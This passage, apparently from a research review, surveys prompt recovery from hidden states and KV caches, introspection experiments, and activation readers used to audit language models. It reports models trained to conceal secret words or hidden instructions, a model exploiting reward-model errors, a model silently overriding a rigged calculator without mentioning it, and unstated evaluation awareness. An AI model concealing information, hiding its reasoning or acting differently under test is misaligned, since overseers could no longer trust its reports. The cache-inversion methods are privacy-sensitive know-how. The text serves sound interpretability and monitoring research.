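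Other search methods are less reliable, even though the states identify the prompt just as well. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for a continuous vector that reproduced each observed state, then looked for the nearest real token. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token GPT-2 Small prompts exactly. With more search steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 97.5% but took about 27 seconds per token. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token.

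Most errors in the slower method involved common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the continuous vector leads to the wrong neighbour. Names, digits and technical terms have more distinctive embeddings, and the method recovered them much better. A mistake also spoils the rest of the reconstruction, because every later step builds on the wrong text. Słowikowski and Majewski found that the mismatch between predicted and observed states then jumps by many orders of magnitude, so an attacker who doesn't know the original prompt can still tell that the reconstruction has failed.

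### Decoding a single vector

Both methods depend on having a state for every position. With only the last state, an exhaustive search has to test whole prompts instead of one token at a time, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. With all ten states, SIPIT needs at most about 500,000 trials. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for the single-vector case to future work.

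*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) tested how much of the input a trained network can recover from this one vector. Badger kept each language model fixed and trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from the model's last state at the last position. The table gives the percentage of tokens in ordinary web text that the decoder identified correctly.

| Input length (tokens) | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
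|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.8 | 35.7 |
| 64 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| 256 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 512 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

At 512 tokens, these models did little better than a smaller transformer with random weights, which scored 4.7%. Morris and colleagues had recovered much more from a single list of probabilities. Badger attributes the difference to Morris and colleagues' shorter and less varied prompts.

Badger concludes that the vectors contain relatively little information about the input. That is too strong if it means the information is gone, since the theorem guarantees that different inputs produce different vectors. The experiment measures what a decoder can learn to extract with limited training, about 24 hours on one modern graphics processor. Still, information that nobody can extract has little practical use.

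The limit comes from the training objective, not the size of the vector. A transformer that Badger trained to reproduce its input from one vector identified 95.4% of tokens in 256-token texts. Training on next-token prediction does not reward a model for storing the whole text in its last state, because attention can retrieve earlier details from the cache when needed.

### Recovering text from the cache

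The keys and values in a KV cache also reveal the text, though they are not the full hidden states that SIPIT uses. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has both the cache and the model's weights, such as a company that runs the model on its own servers.

The researchers first tried to reverse the calculation that produces the cached keys. Leaving aside the adjustment for position, a key is k = Wx, where x is the state entering the attention layer, so x = W⁻¹k if W has an inverse. In the first layer of the older LLaMA-7B, this recovered the token embeddings, and hence the text, almost perfectly. It fails in most newer models, which save memory by storing fewer numbers per token than x contains, so W has no inverse. In deeper layers, x already combines information from many tokens, so even recovering it correctly doesn't directly identify a word.

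Their second method resembles SIPIT. It tries candidate tokens, starting with the model's most probable ones, and compares the resulting cache entries with the stolen ones. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which measure from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order.

| Method | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the calculation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
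| Matching tokens | 0.825 | 0.443 | 0.564 |
| Matching tokens, with tuned thresholds | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

The untuned version sometimes accepts a wrong token before it reaches the right one. In one example from Luo and colleagues, it gets each token right about 92% of the time, which leaves only a 43% chance of getting ten in a row. Tuning on known inputs removes nearly all of these errors. But the attacker needs the weights of the model that produced the cache. When the researchers used LLaMA-7B to decode a cache from LLaMA-2-7B, they recovered almost nothing.

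They also added the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and had the model itself continue from there. This scored 0.447 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.29 and 0.69 for the other models whose weights the attacker had. The models' output therefore contained much less of the text than an outside search could recover from the same cache. Some of the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they may have been able to read more than they repeated. A model reads its cache the same way whenever it answers a question about earlier text, so repeating the text does not show access to anything beyond the words.

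### Words put in a model's mouth

An experimenter can test whether a model uses more than the text by changing the cached activations and leaving the text unchanged. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test whether models can recognise their own choices.

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

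A model could reach this answer by inferring from the text what it would have said, or by consulting what it had prepared to say when it first read the sentence. To tell these apart, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the inserted reply. The vector was the model's activation when it was asked to talk about bread, minus its average activation for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 then denied intending the word significantly less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it.

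The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and several controls. A vector for a word other than the inserted one did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the right vector only at the later question. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the vector had changed how the model read the sentence. The effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the layers. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, though many other models showed it to some degree.

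The judgement therefore depends on cached information that the text does not supply. It is less clear that this information records an intention. The vector might make the sentence seem more related to bread, so that "bread" would be a natural answer for a model working out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recalculating from the raw text and reading a stored intention.

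Models also have clues in the text itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this without changing any activations. They collected simple choices, such as whether to play indie or blockbuster games, and kept those where a model gave the same answer to seven versions of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, presented it as the model's own, and asked the model whether it had written everything attributed to it.

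Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where the researchers put them, and never disowned text that it had written. More explicit prompting raised detection to as much as 95% in one setting. Claude models relied heavily on style, noticing inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it and less often when it imitated their own style. In a separate test on longer transcripts, the software accidentally added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written those messages.

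Models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion, and the two behaviours were only weakly correlated across models (r = 0.08). A correct answer about who wrote a passage is therefore poor evidence that a model used its earlier activations, unless the experimenter has ruled out clues from style, content and formatting.

### A concept planted in the cache

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed these clues by keeping the text identical in every comparison. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. While the model processed a first message and a fixed reply, they added a vector for a concept, such as love or death, to layers 21 to 42. The altered activations went into the KV cache. The researchers then stopped adding the vector, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and measured the probability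 that it would answer "yes".

Rebuilding the cache from the text would erase the concept, so the trials without an injection show how the model answers from the text alone. With a plain explanation of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried adding a document that explained how information flows through the cache and summarised Lindsey's findings. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

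The injection might simply make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To check, the researchers asked unrelated questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. But this control could miss a general bias towards "yes". The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" to the main question by about 80, and if the probability of "yes" to an obvious question started at 0.001%, the same multiplication would raise it only to about 0.08%. The model was less certain about questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. On those, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions it shifted more than on the question about injected thoughts.

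Two further controls are more convincing. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so a disturbance alone does not explain the result. The model could also often pick the concept from a numbered list of nine, which the researchers shuffled between trials. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the true concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The model reached 1.05 bits with the document about the cache and 1.66 bits with the most effective prompt. Under that prompt it identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89%, but never cats or bread.

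The researchers also converted the activations of intermediate layers directly into token probabilities. Around layers 58 to 62, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the injection was therefore present in the model even when its answer was "no". The cause of the late drop is unknown, but it may be training that discourages models from claiming unusual abilities.

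Results varied greatly with the wording. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68–84% accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection (guessing would give 50%). When the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had changed the model's weights, accuracy was about the same as with the correct explanation, so the model apparently could not tell what kind of change they had made. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when it was given the same document that had helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

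By the definitions used here, the model represents the planted concept and can sometimes report it. But it may do so because the concept is still active in the cache and makes related answers more likely, rather than because it detected a disturbance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out, and other researchers disagree about how far such reports count as introspection. The experiment also provides little evidence about normal use, where everything in the cache follows from the text.

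### Saved user memories

The memories that some chat products keep about a user, such as "is vegetarian", are part of the prompt, so the model processes them like any other text. Anyone who obtained a conversation's cache and the model's weights could in principle recover these memories by the same matching method as the rest of the prompt.

Inferring the notes from replies is harder. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity theorem from hidden states to next-token probabilities, so in exact arithmetic the complete list of probabilities identifies the whole prompt, including any notes. But replies contain only sampled words, and a note about diet may not affect any of them until someone asks about food.

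A later model that trains on the replies, but not the notes, would learn an average over users. If m stands for the notes, x for the visible conversation and y for the reply, the best prediction is

p(y | x) = Σₘ P(m | x) p(y | m, x)

Suppose a fifth of users have a note saying they are vegetarian. The assistant always suggests a vegetarian dish to them, and does so for a quarter of everyone else. The later model should then suggest a vegetarian dish in 40% of its first replies (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25). It would have learned nothing about any particular person, though it could still adjust its prediction as a conversation went on.

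Having memories might leave a more distinctive trace in how replies are worded. If many replies begin with phrases such as "Since you don't eat meat" when the user hasn't mentioned their diet, a later model could learn from them to refer to personal details that are not in the conversation. Without notes to draw on, it would have to make those details up.

This remains a conjecture. The inversion and distillation experiments described earlier used instructions and preferences rather than notes that differ between users, so they support it only by analogy. A direct test would generate replies to the same questions with and without memories, train a separate student model on each set, and compare how often the students invent facts about the user.

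## Language models trained to read activations

The wording of a question strongly affects whether a model reports a concept planted in its cache. A probe avoids this problem, but it can detect only the feature it learned from labelled examples. An activation reader is a language model trained to take activations as input and describe them or answer questions about them. Researchers could use a reliable reader to find out what instructions a model was following, or what it had worked out before it replied, without training a new probe for each question.

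### From system prompts to general questions

The design goes back to LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. They used artificial conversations in which a system prompt gave the assistant a personality, such as a pirate's, or set some constraint. They ran a model on each conversation, saved some of its activations, and trained a second model to read those activations and answer questions such as what the assistant's tone was. The system prompt determined the correct answer. In some examples the activations came from the system prompt, but in others they came only from the user's message, or from the message and the reply, so the second model had to use information about the prompt that attention had carried forward.

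Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks and tested them on questions unlike any in the training data. Each oracle is a copy of the model it reads, called the target, with added LoRA matrices that the researchers train. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens (one for each activation vector) and a question in plain English. For example, the question about three vectors from a film review might be whether the sentiment is positive.

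The vectors enter after the oracle's second layer. If hᵢ is the oracle's own state at the i-th placeholder and vᵢ is the target's activation, the new state is

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The formula rescales the target's vector to the length of the oracle's own state before adding it. For example, if hᵢ has length 10 and vᵢ is (3, 4), which has length 5, the software adds (6, 8). The same oracle can therefore take vectors from different layers, or differences between vectors, without further adjustment for their size. But the software would also add (6, 8) if vᵢ were (30, 40), so the oracle receives no information about how strong the original activation was. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because replacing the oracle's state made activations grow excessively during training.

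Each oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind came from the LatentQA data. The second came from seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle received the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and had to write up to 20 of the tokens just before or after them. Any unlabeled text can provide examples of this third kind. Training on all three kinds gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

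### Secrets that are missing from the text

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each hint at a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. Some other versions answer as if the user had a particular gender but deny having that information. A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows but does not reveal hidden instructions written in base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people. The oracles had trained only on activations from the unmodified models.

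The oracle was right about secret words 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. It scored 59% on hidden instructions, compared with 52%. Researchers also had to tune the existing methods by hand for each task, while they could use the oracle by asking it a single question. On one of the three tasks, however, the best result came from a method that ignores activations, which made the model complete a message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

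The secret-word test provides stronger evidence than the hidden-instruction test. The word is stored only in the altered model's weights, so an oracle could not find it by reconstructing the prompt. The base64 instruction, however, is in the prompt, so an oracle that recovered the encoded text might be able to decode it.

The researchers also used oracles to compare two models. They ran an original model and a fine-tuned version on the same text and gave the oracle the difference,

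v = h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)

Both models process the same text, so the difference between their activations reflects what fine-tuning changed. The six fine-tuned models were trained to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An auditing program that read the oracle's descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5, where 2 means identifying the subject of the training. A specialised method did equally well, but only after being tuned for each task.

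### Explanations trained by reconstruction

To train an oracle to answer questions, researchers need to know the correct answers, and nobody knows everything that an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from the target. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If R(z) is its attempt, both models train to minimise the average of

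‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, where a description earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

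This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, let alone true, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text, and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Training on the summaries alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as their scores improved. With the summaries, the researchers found little sign of a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

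Some explanations describe processing that does not appear in the model's text. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator and then relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence the output, supported this account.

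The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone grabbing a carrot. The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, the model's usual rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activations. With a large enough addition, the rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" in roughly half the attempts. The model therefore uses at least some of what the explanation described.

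### Invented details

Explanations from these autoencoders contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens as well. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

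With more training, the explanations became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew the answer, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how far the training objective favours plausible explanations. The researchers started some autoencoders with plausible explanations and others with implausible ones, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. Training raised plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the autoencoders that started with implausible explanations, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in the others. If this holds at larger scale, the quality of an explanation may depend more on the initial summaries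 than on the reconstruction training that follows.

### Whether the reader is reading or guessing

The main objection to activation readers is that they can give a correct answer without reading anything about how the target processed its input. Activations almost always determine the text that produced them, so a reader could recover part of the text and answer from that alone. One of the three tasks used to train activation oracles rewards a reader for recovering neighbouring text. A reader is also a language model, so it can guess from its own knowledge.

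If the hidden feature is itself a text, such as a system prompt, the researcher wants to recover that text. The objection matters when someone uses the answer as evidence of what the model inferred, intended or believed. Researchers can control for text recovery by giving the same question and the full text to an ordinary language model, much as a text-only classifier controls for shortcuts in probing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would probably score highly on all five of their tests of informativeness.

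Researchers who raised the objection in 2025 also designed a test for it, PersonaQA. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as a favourite food or board game, and then gave the models only a person's name. The prompt does not contain the facts, so a reader model has to get them from the fine-tuned model's activations. In that study, reader models trained with LatentQA did not do significantly better than chance.

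Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test, with 100 invented people and six facts about each. Their oracles answered about 14% of open questions correctly on three open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5 they reached 35%. The low scores may partly reflect how the models stored the facts. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions correctly, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

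A reader's own knowledge is harder to exclude when the reader starts as a copy of the model under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, a system that scores replies during training. This version of Haiku had learned about the errors from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Auditing agents that could consult the autoencoders' explanations often discovered this cause without access to the training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information from the documents. The activations may have triggered the verbaliser's knowledge of the study without containing much detail about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as eliciting the altered model's latent knowledge.

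*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. It used verbalisers made from four original models, which had never learned the secret words, and gave them the difference between the activations of an altered model and its original on the same text. The verbalisers named the secret word for most of the altered models. The most informative positions were in a fixed prompt that preceded the user's message and had nothing to do with the word. Neither the text nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain this result, so the word must have left a trace in the activations.

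The same study tested whether a verbaliser responds sensibly to a vector that no text produced. The researchers combined activations from three words, as in

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

and checked whether the description mentioned the fourth word of the analogy, here "queen". At the positions of the words themselves, it did so in 80–87% of descriptions, and it almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when the activation of the third word alone never produced the answer, the combination did so 77–82% of the time. A verbaliser therefore does more than retrieve a text it has seen, though its knowledge of which words belong together may still help it to complete the analogy.

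### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description can reflect information in an activation and still be wrong about how the model uses it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction cannot detect this kind of error. To earn a high reward, a description only has to contain enough information to pick out the right activation.

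In their example, the first part of an explanation is that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the reward would be the same if the second part were missing, or if it were false in a way that did not change the reconstruction.

The formula for the reward makes the point clearer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rescale the vectors to a common length, so that the reward depends only on the angle between the original and its reconstruction:

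r = −2(1 − cos θ)

If a true account and a false account each lead to a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original, both receive a reward of −0.2. In practice, the reconstructor may produce different vectors from the two accounts, but the reward depends only on how close each vector is to the original, not on whether the account is true.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an intervention. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas that seemed to lead to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered Sacramento, as they had predicted. The prediction could have failed if they had been wrong about the Texas feature's role.

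The rhyme experiment is also an intervention, which partly answers the criticism. Changing the explanation from a rabbit to a mouse predicted a change in the model's behaviour that often occurred. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but reply that the evidence comes from steering the model and observing its output, so the reconstruction score still does not support the explanation. The effect of an edit may also have several interpretations. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an explanation to say that the model would be penalised, not rewarded, for even numbers, and the model produced more odd ones. The edit could have changed a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

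The distinction matters in practice for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for references to a test in explanations at 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's replies. They found such references in 4% of ordinary coding conversations, and in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The references became more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness, and tended to become less frequent when they made the prompts more realistic.

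This is good evidence that the explanations track some difference between tests and ordinary use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the measurements would change in the same way if the model represented only that a prompt looks artificial or resembles a benchmark. No one can check the model's belief directly, so the recommendation to confirm an explanation by another method is hardest to follow for hidden beliefs and motives, which auditors most want to find.

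### Confidence

Activation oracles answer fluently even when they are wrong, so an auditor needs to know which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of estimating whether an answer is right. The comparison used the secret-word task and four oracles, whose accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%.

Asking an oracle for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In two examples where the secret word was "blue", it reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Torrielli and colleagues also asked the question 20 times with some randomness and measured confidence as the percentage of responses that gave the most frequent answer. In the same two examples, this confidence was 75% for the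 right answer and 10% for the wrong one. This method was the best calibrated for free-text answers, meaning that its percentages came closest to how often the answers were right.

If the auditor can list the possible answers in advance, it is better to calculate the oracle's probability of each. With C as the list of candidates, the confidence in word w is

c(w) = p(w) / Σ p(w′), summed over every w′ in C

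Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.5, "moon" 0.06 and the other 19 candidates 0.04 between them. In free text it would probably write "secret", which is no help. If it had to choose from the candidates, it would pick "moon" with 60% confidence. Restricting the choice to a list was more accurate than free text for every oracle, and in some cases more than twice as accurate. An oracle that answers wrongly in free text may therefore still have detected some trace of the word. But a list limits what an auditor can discover, and auditors searching for an unknown feature may not have a list.

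The results also depend on which layer the activations come from. The oracle was right only 6% of the time with activations from halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 41% from three quarters of the way through. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues similarly found that explanations from a later layer of the altered Haiku model mentioned its specific biases but not the reward model behind them.

### Blind spots acquired in training

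Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a reader on activations from the model it will examine can make the reader worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on activations from either the original model or one of the copies. The table shows how often each type of oracle named the hidden word, for models that gave hints and were trained only on the word-guessing game.

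| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word (%) | Exact word or a close associate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

These scores are much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that the activations came from the models' replies, some of which contained hints about the word. That does not explain the differences between the oracles, because all three types received activations from the same models.

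When an oracle with a blind spot left the hidden word out of its answer, probes could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to the later processing that turns those activations into an answer. With models trained to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another, but training on the matching model still gave no reliable advantage.

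One possible cause is that the oracle learned to ignore a trace of the word that was present throughout its training but never helped it answer the training questions. Similarly, a predictor gains nothing by inferring a feature that never varies. If so, a reader trained only on a product that always uses the same system prompt could fail to detect that prompt. A developer could guard against this by varying the prompt during training, or by using a reader trained on the model without the prompt.

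### Whether a model explains itself best

Most activation readers start as copies of the models they read. This is convenient, and it would also give the readers an advantage if models had privileged access to their own internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this advantage in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training different models to explain the same target.

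In the first task, the explainer receives a direction in the target's residual stream and describes the inputs that activate it. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate a direction, a good description would be "city names". The researchers trained the explainers on features that a sparse autoencoder found in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on new features, on whole activations, and on differences between activations.

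The table shows the results on a scale up to 100. The scores for features compare each description with a reference description. The other scores measure how well a description predicts where in a text the direction will be active.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
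| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning activations | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model did, but the closely related Llama 3 8B did equally well. An explainer's success depended on how similar its activations were to the target's, as Li and colleagues also conclude. The 70-billion-parameter model improved greatly when the researchers first trained a linear map from the target's activations to its own. Qwen had to learn such a map while learning the task, which made the same vectors harder for it to use. These results show that a model is better at reading another model's activations when its own are similar, but they don't show that a model has special knowledge of itself.

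A matching explainer also learns from less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score on new features, compared with 35% for Qwen.

The other two tasks were to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. In one, the researchers transplanted activations between prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In the other, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict the effect of removing the hint. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

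| Explainer | Transplanted activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The hint task is a better test of privileged access because the explainer receives only text, so it does not need to translate another model's activations. Qwen's advantage was also larger on this task, probably because the explainer began as a copy of the target. If the explainer can work out how it would answer without the hint, it can predict the target's answer well. This advantage over another model comes from having nearly the same weights and does not require any record of how the target reached its answer.

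The target also stayed fixed while the explainer trained, so the explainer was describing an earlier version of itself. Li and colleagues note that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. The untrained model predicted that the hint would make a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although it did in about half. If a model has useful access to its own decision rules, that access may therefore stay hidden until the model is trained to report them.

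### Use in monitoring

Anthropic has begun to use activation readers before anyone has settled these questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it consulted natural language autoencoders in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards safety work with results expected within 18 months. Part of the reason is that written reasoning may reveal less about newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

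OpenAI has similarly reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

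## Networks that learn a model of their own attention or layers

Activation readers interpret a model from outside, and training them puts no pressure on the model to represent its own processing. Researchers can apply such pressure to small artificial agents and see whether they develop a self-representation.

Much of this work tests attention schema theory, which *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) presents as an account of awareness. According to the theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, much as it models the body, and uses this model to control what it attends to. On this account, people believe they are aware of things because the model describes their attention but leaves out how attention works.

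Researchers can use machines to test the claim about control without taking a position on awareness. Graziano and Webb expect the brain's model of its own attention to be rough, leaving out details the brain has no use for, such as the competition between nerve signals. The conjecture about language models likewise requires only partial rules about their infrastructure.

### An agent with a spare square

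Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, gave an agent a hard-wired display of where its attention was. The agent learned poorly without it. This showed that a model of attention can help, but not that a network would develop one. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*, therefore removed the hard-wired display.

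Their agent watches a grid in which a ball, a single black pixel, falls from the top row to the bottom. At every step, noise turns each pixel black with probability 0.5, which hides the ball. The agent has a three-by-three-pixel attention window that is free of noise. It has to keep this window on the ball and move a paddle to catch the ball, but nothing marks the window's edges.

A second grid contains only a black square the same size as the window. Both start in the same place and move down one row per step, and the agent chooses separately whether each moves straight down or diagonally. The reward doesn't depend directly on where the square goes. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, so the square is its only spare way to carry information forward.

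The table gives the agent's performance, converted from its average rewards into percentages.

| Condition | Steps with the ball in the window (%) | Balls caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 97 | 93 |
| Same agent, square moving at random | 62 | 49 |
| Same agent, square removed | 40 | 28 |
| Agent trained without a square | 45 | 29 |
| Agent with a square that copies the window | 97 | 94 |

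The agent depends on the square. To find out what the square contained, Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to locate the window from the square alone. The network was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing among the 64 possible positions. When the square moved at random, the network was still right 40% of the time, because the square started at the window's position and could drift only one column per step. This second baseline is more informative, and it shows that the agent's choices added 21 percentage points.

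The noisy picture also contains clues to the window's position. A network that saw only the picture located the window 60% of the time, and one that also saw the square located it 81% of the time. The square did not follow the window exactly, but an agent whose square was an exact copy did no better. The agent had learned to produce hints that supplemented the picture. A probe that looked for an exact copy of the window's position could have missed these hints.

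The window nearly always contained the ball, so the decoding result could also be explained by a square that followed the ball, and so roughly followed the window, without modeling attention. Examining the steps on which the window had lost the ball could distinguish these explanations. Moving the square at random shows only that the agent needs the square. A more specific test would shift the square by one column and check whether the agent moved its window as if it had misjudged the window's position.

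### When the hints help

Piefke and colleagues trained more agents with different amounts of noise. Randomising the square did the most damage when the noise probability was 0.5, and less when it was lower or higher. The picture alone was least adequate for locating the window when the noise probability was 0.25.

A short calculation helps to explain this. When the window is on the ball, it looks like a patch of nine pixels with exactly one black. If p is the noise probability, a patch of pure noise looks the same with probability

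9p(1 − p)⁸

This is about 22.5% when p is 0.25, 1.8% when p is 0.5, and 0.01% when p is 0.75. The grid therefore has many false windows at 0.25 and almost none at 0.75. When p is 1, everything outside the window is black, so the window's position is obvious. With no noise, the ball is visible, and a window that follows it must be nearby.

A self-representation is therefore most useful when a state matters for the task and is hard to infer from the input. A similar rule determines which hidden features a text predictor benefits from tracking. But usefulness and representation did not match perfectly. At a noise probability of 1, randomising the trained agent's square hardly affected performance, yet the square still contained more information about the window than a random one did. The pattern also comes from only one trained agent at each of five noise levels.

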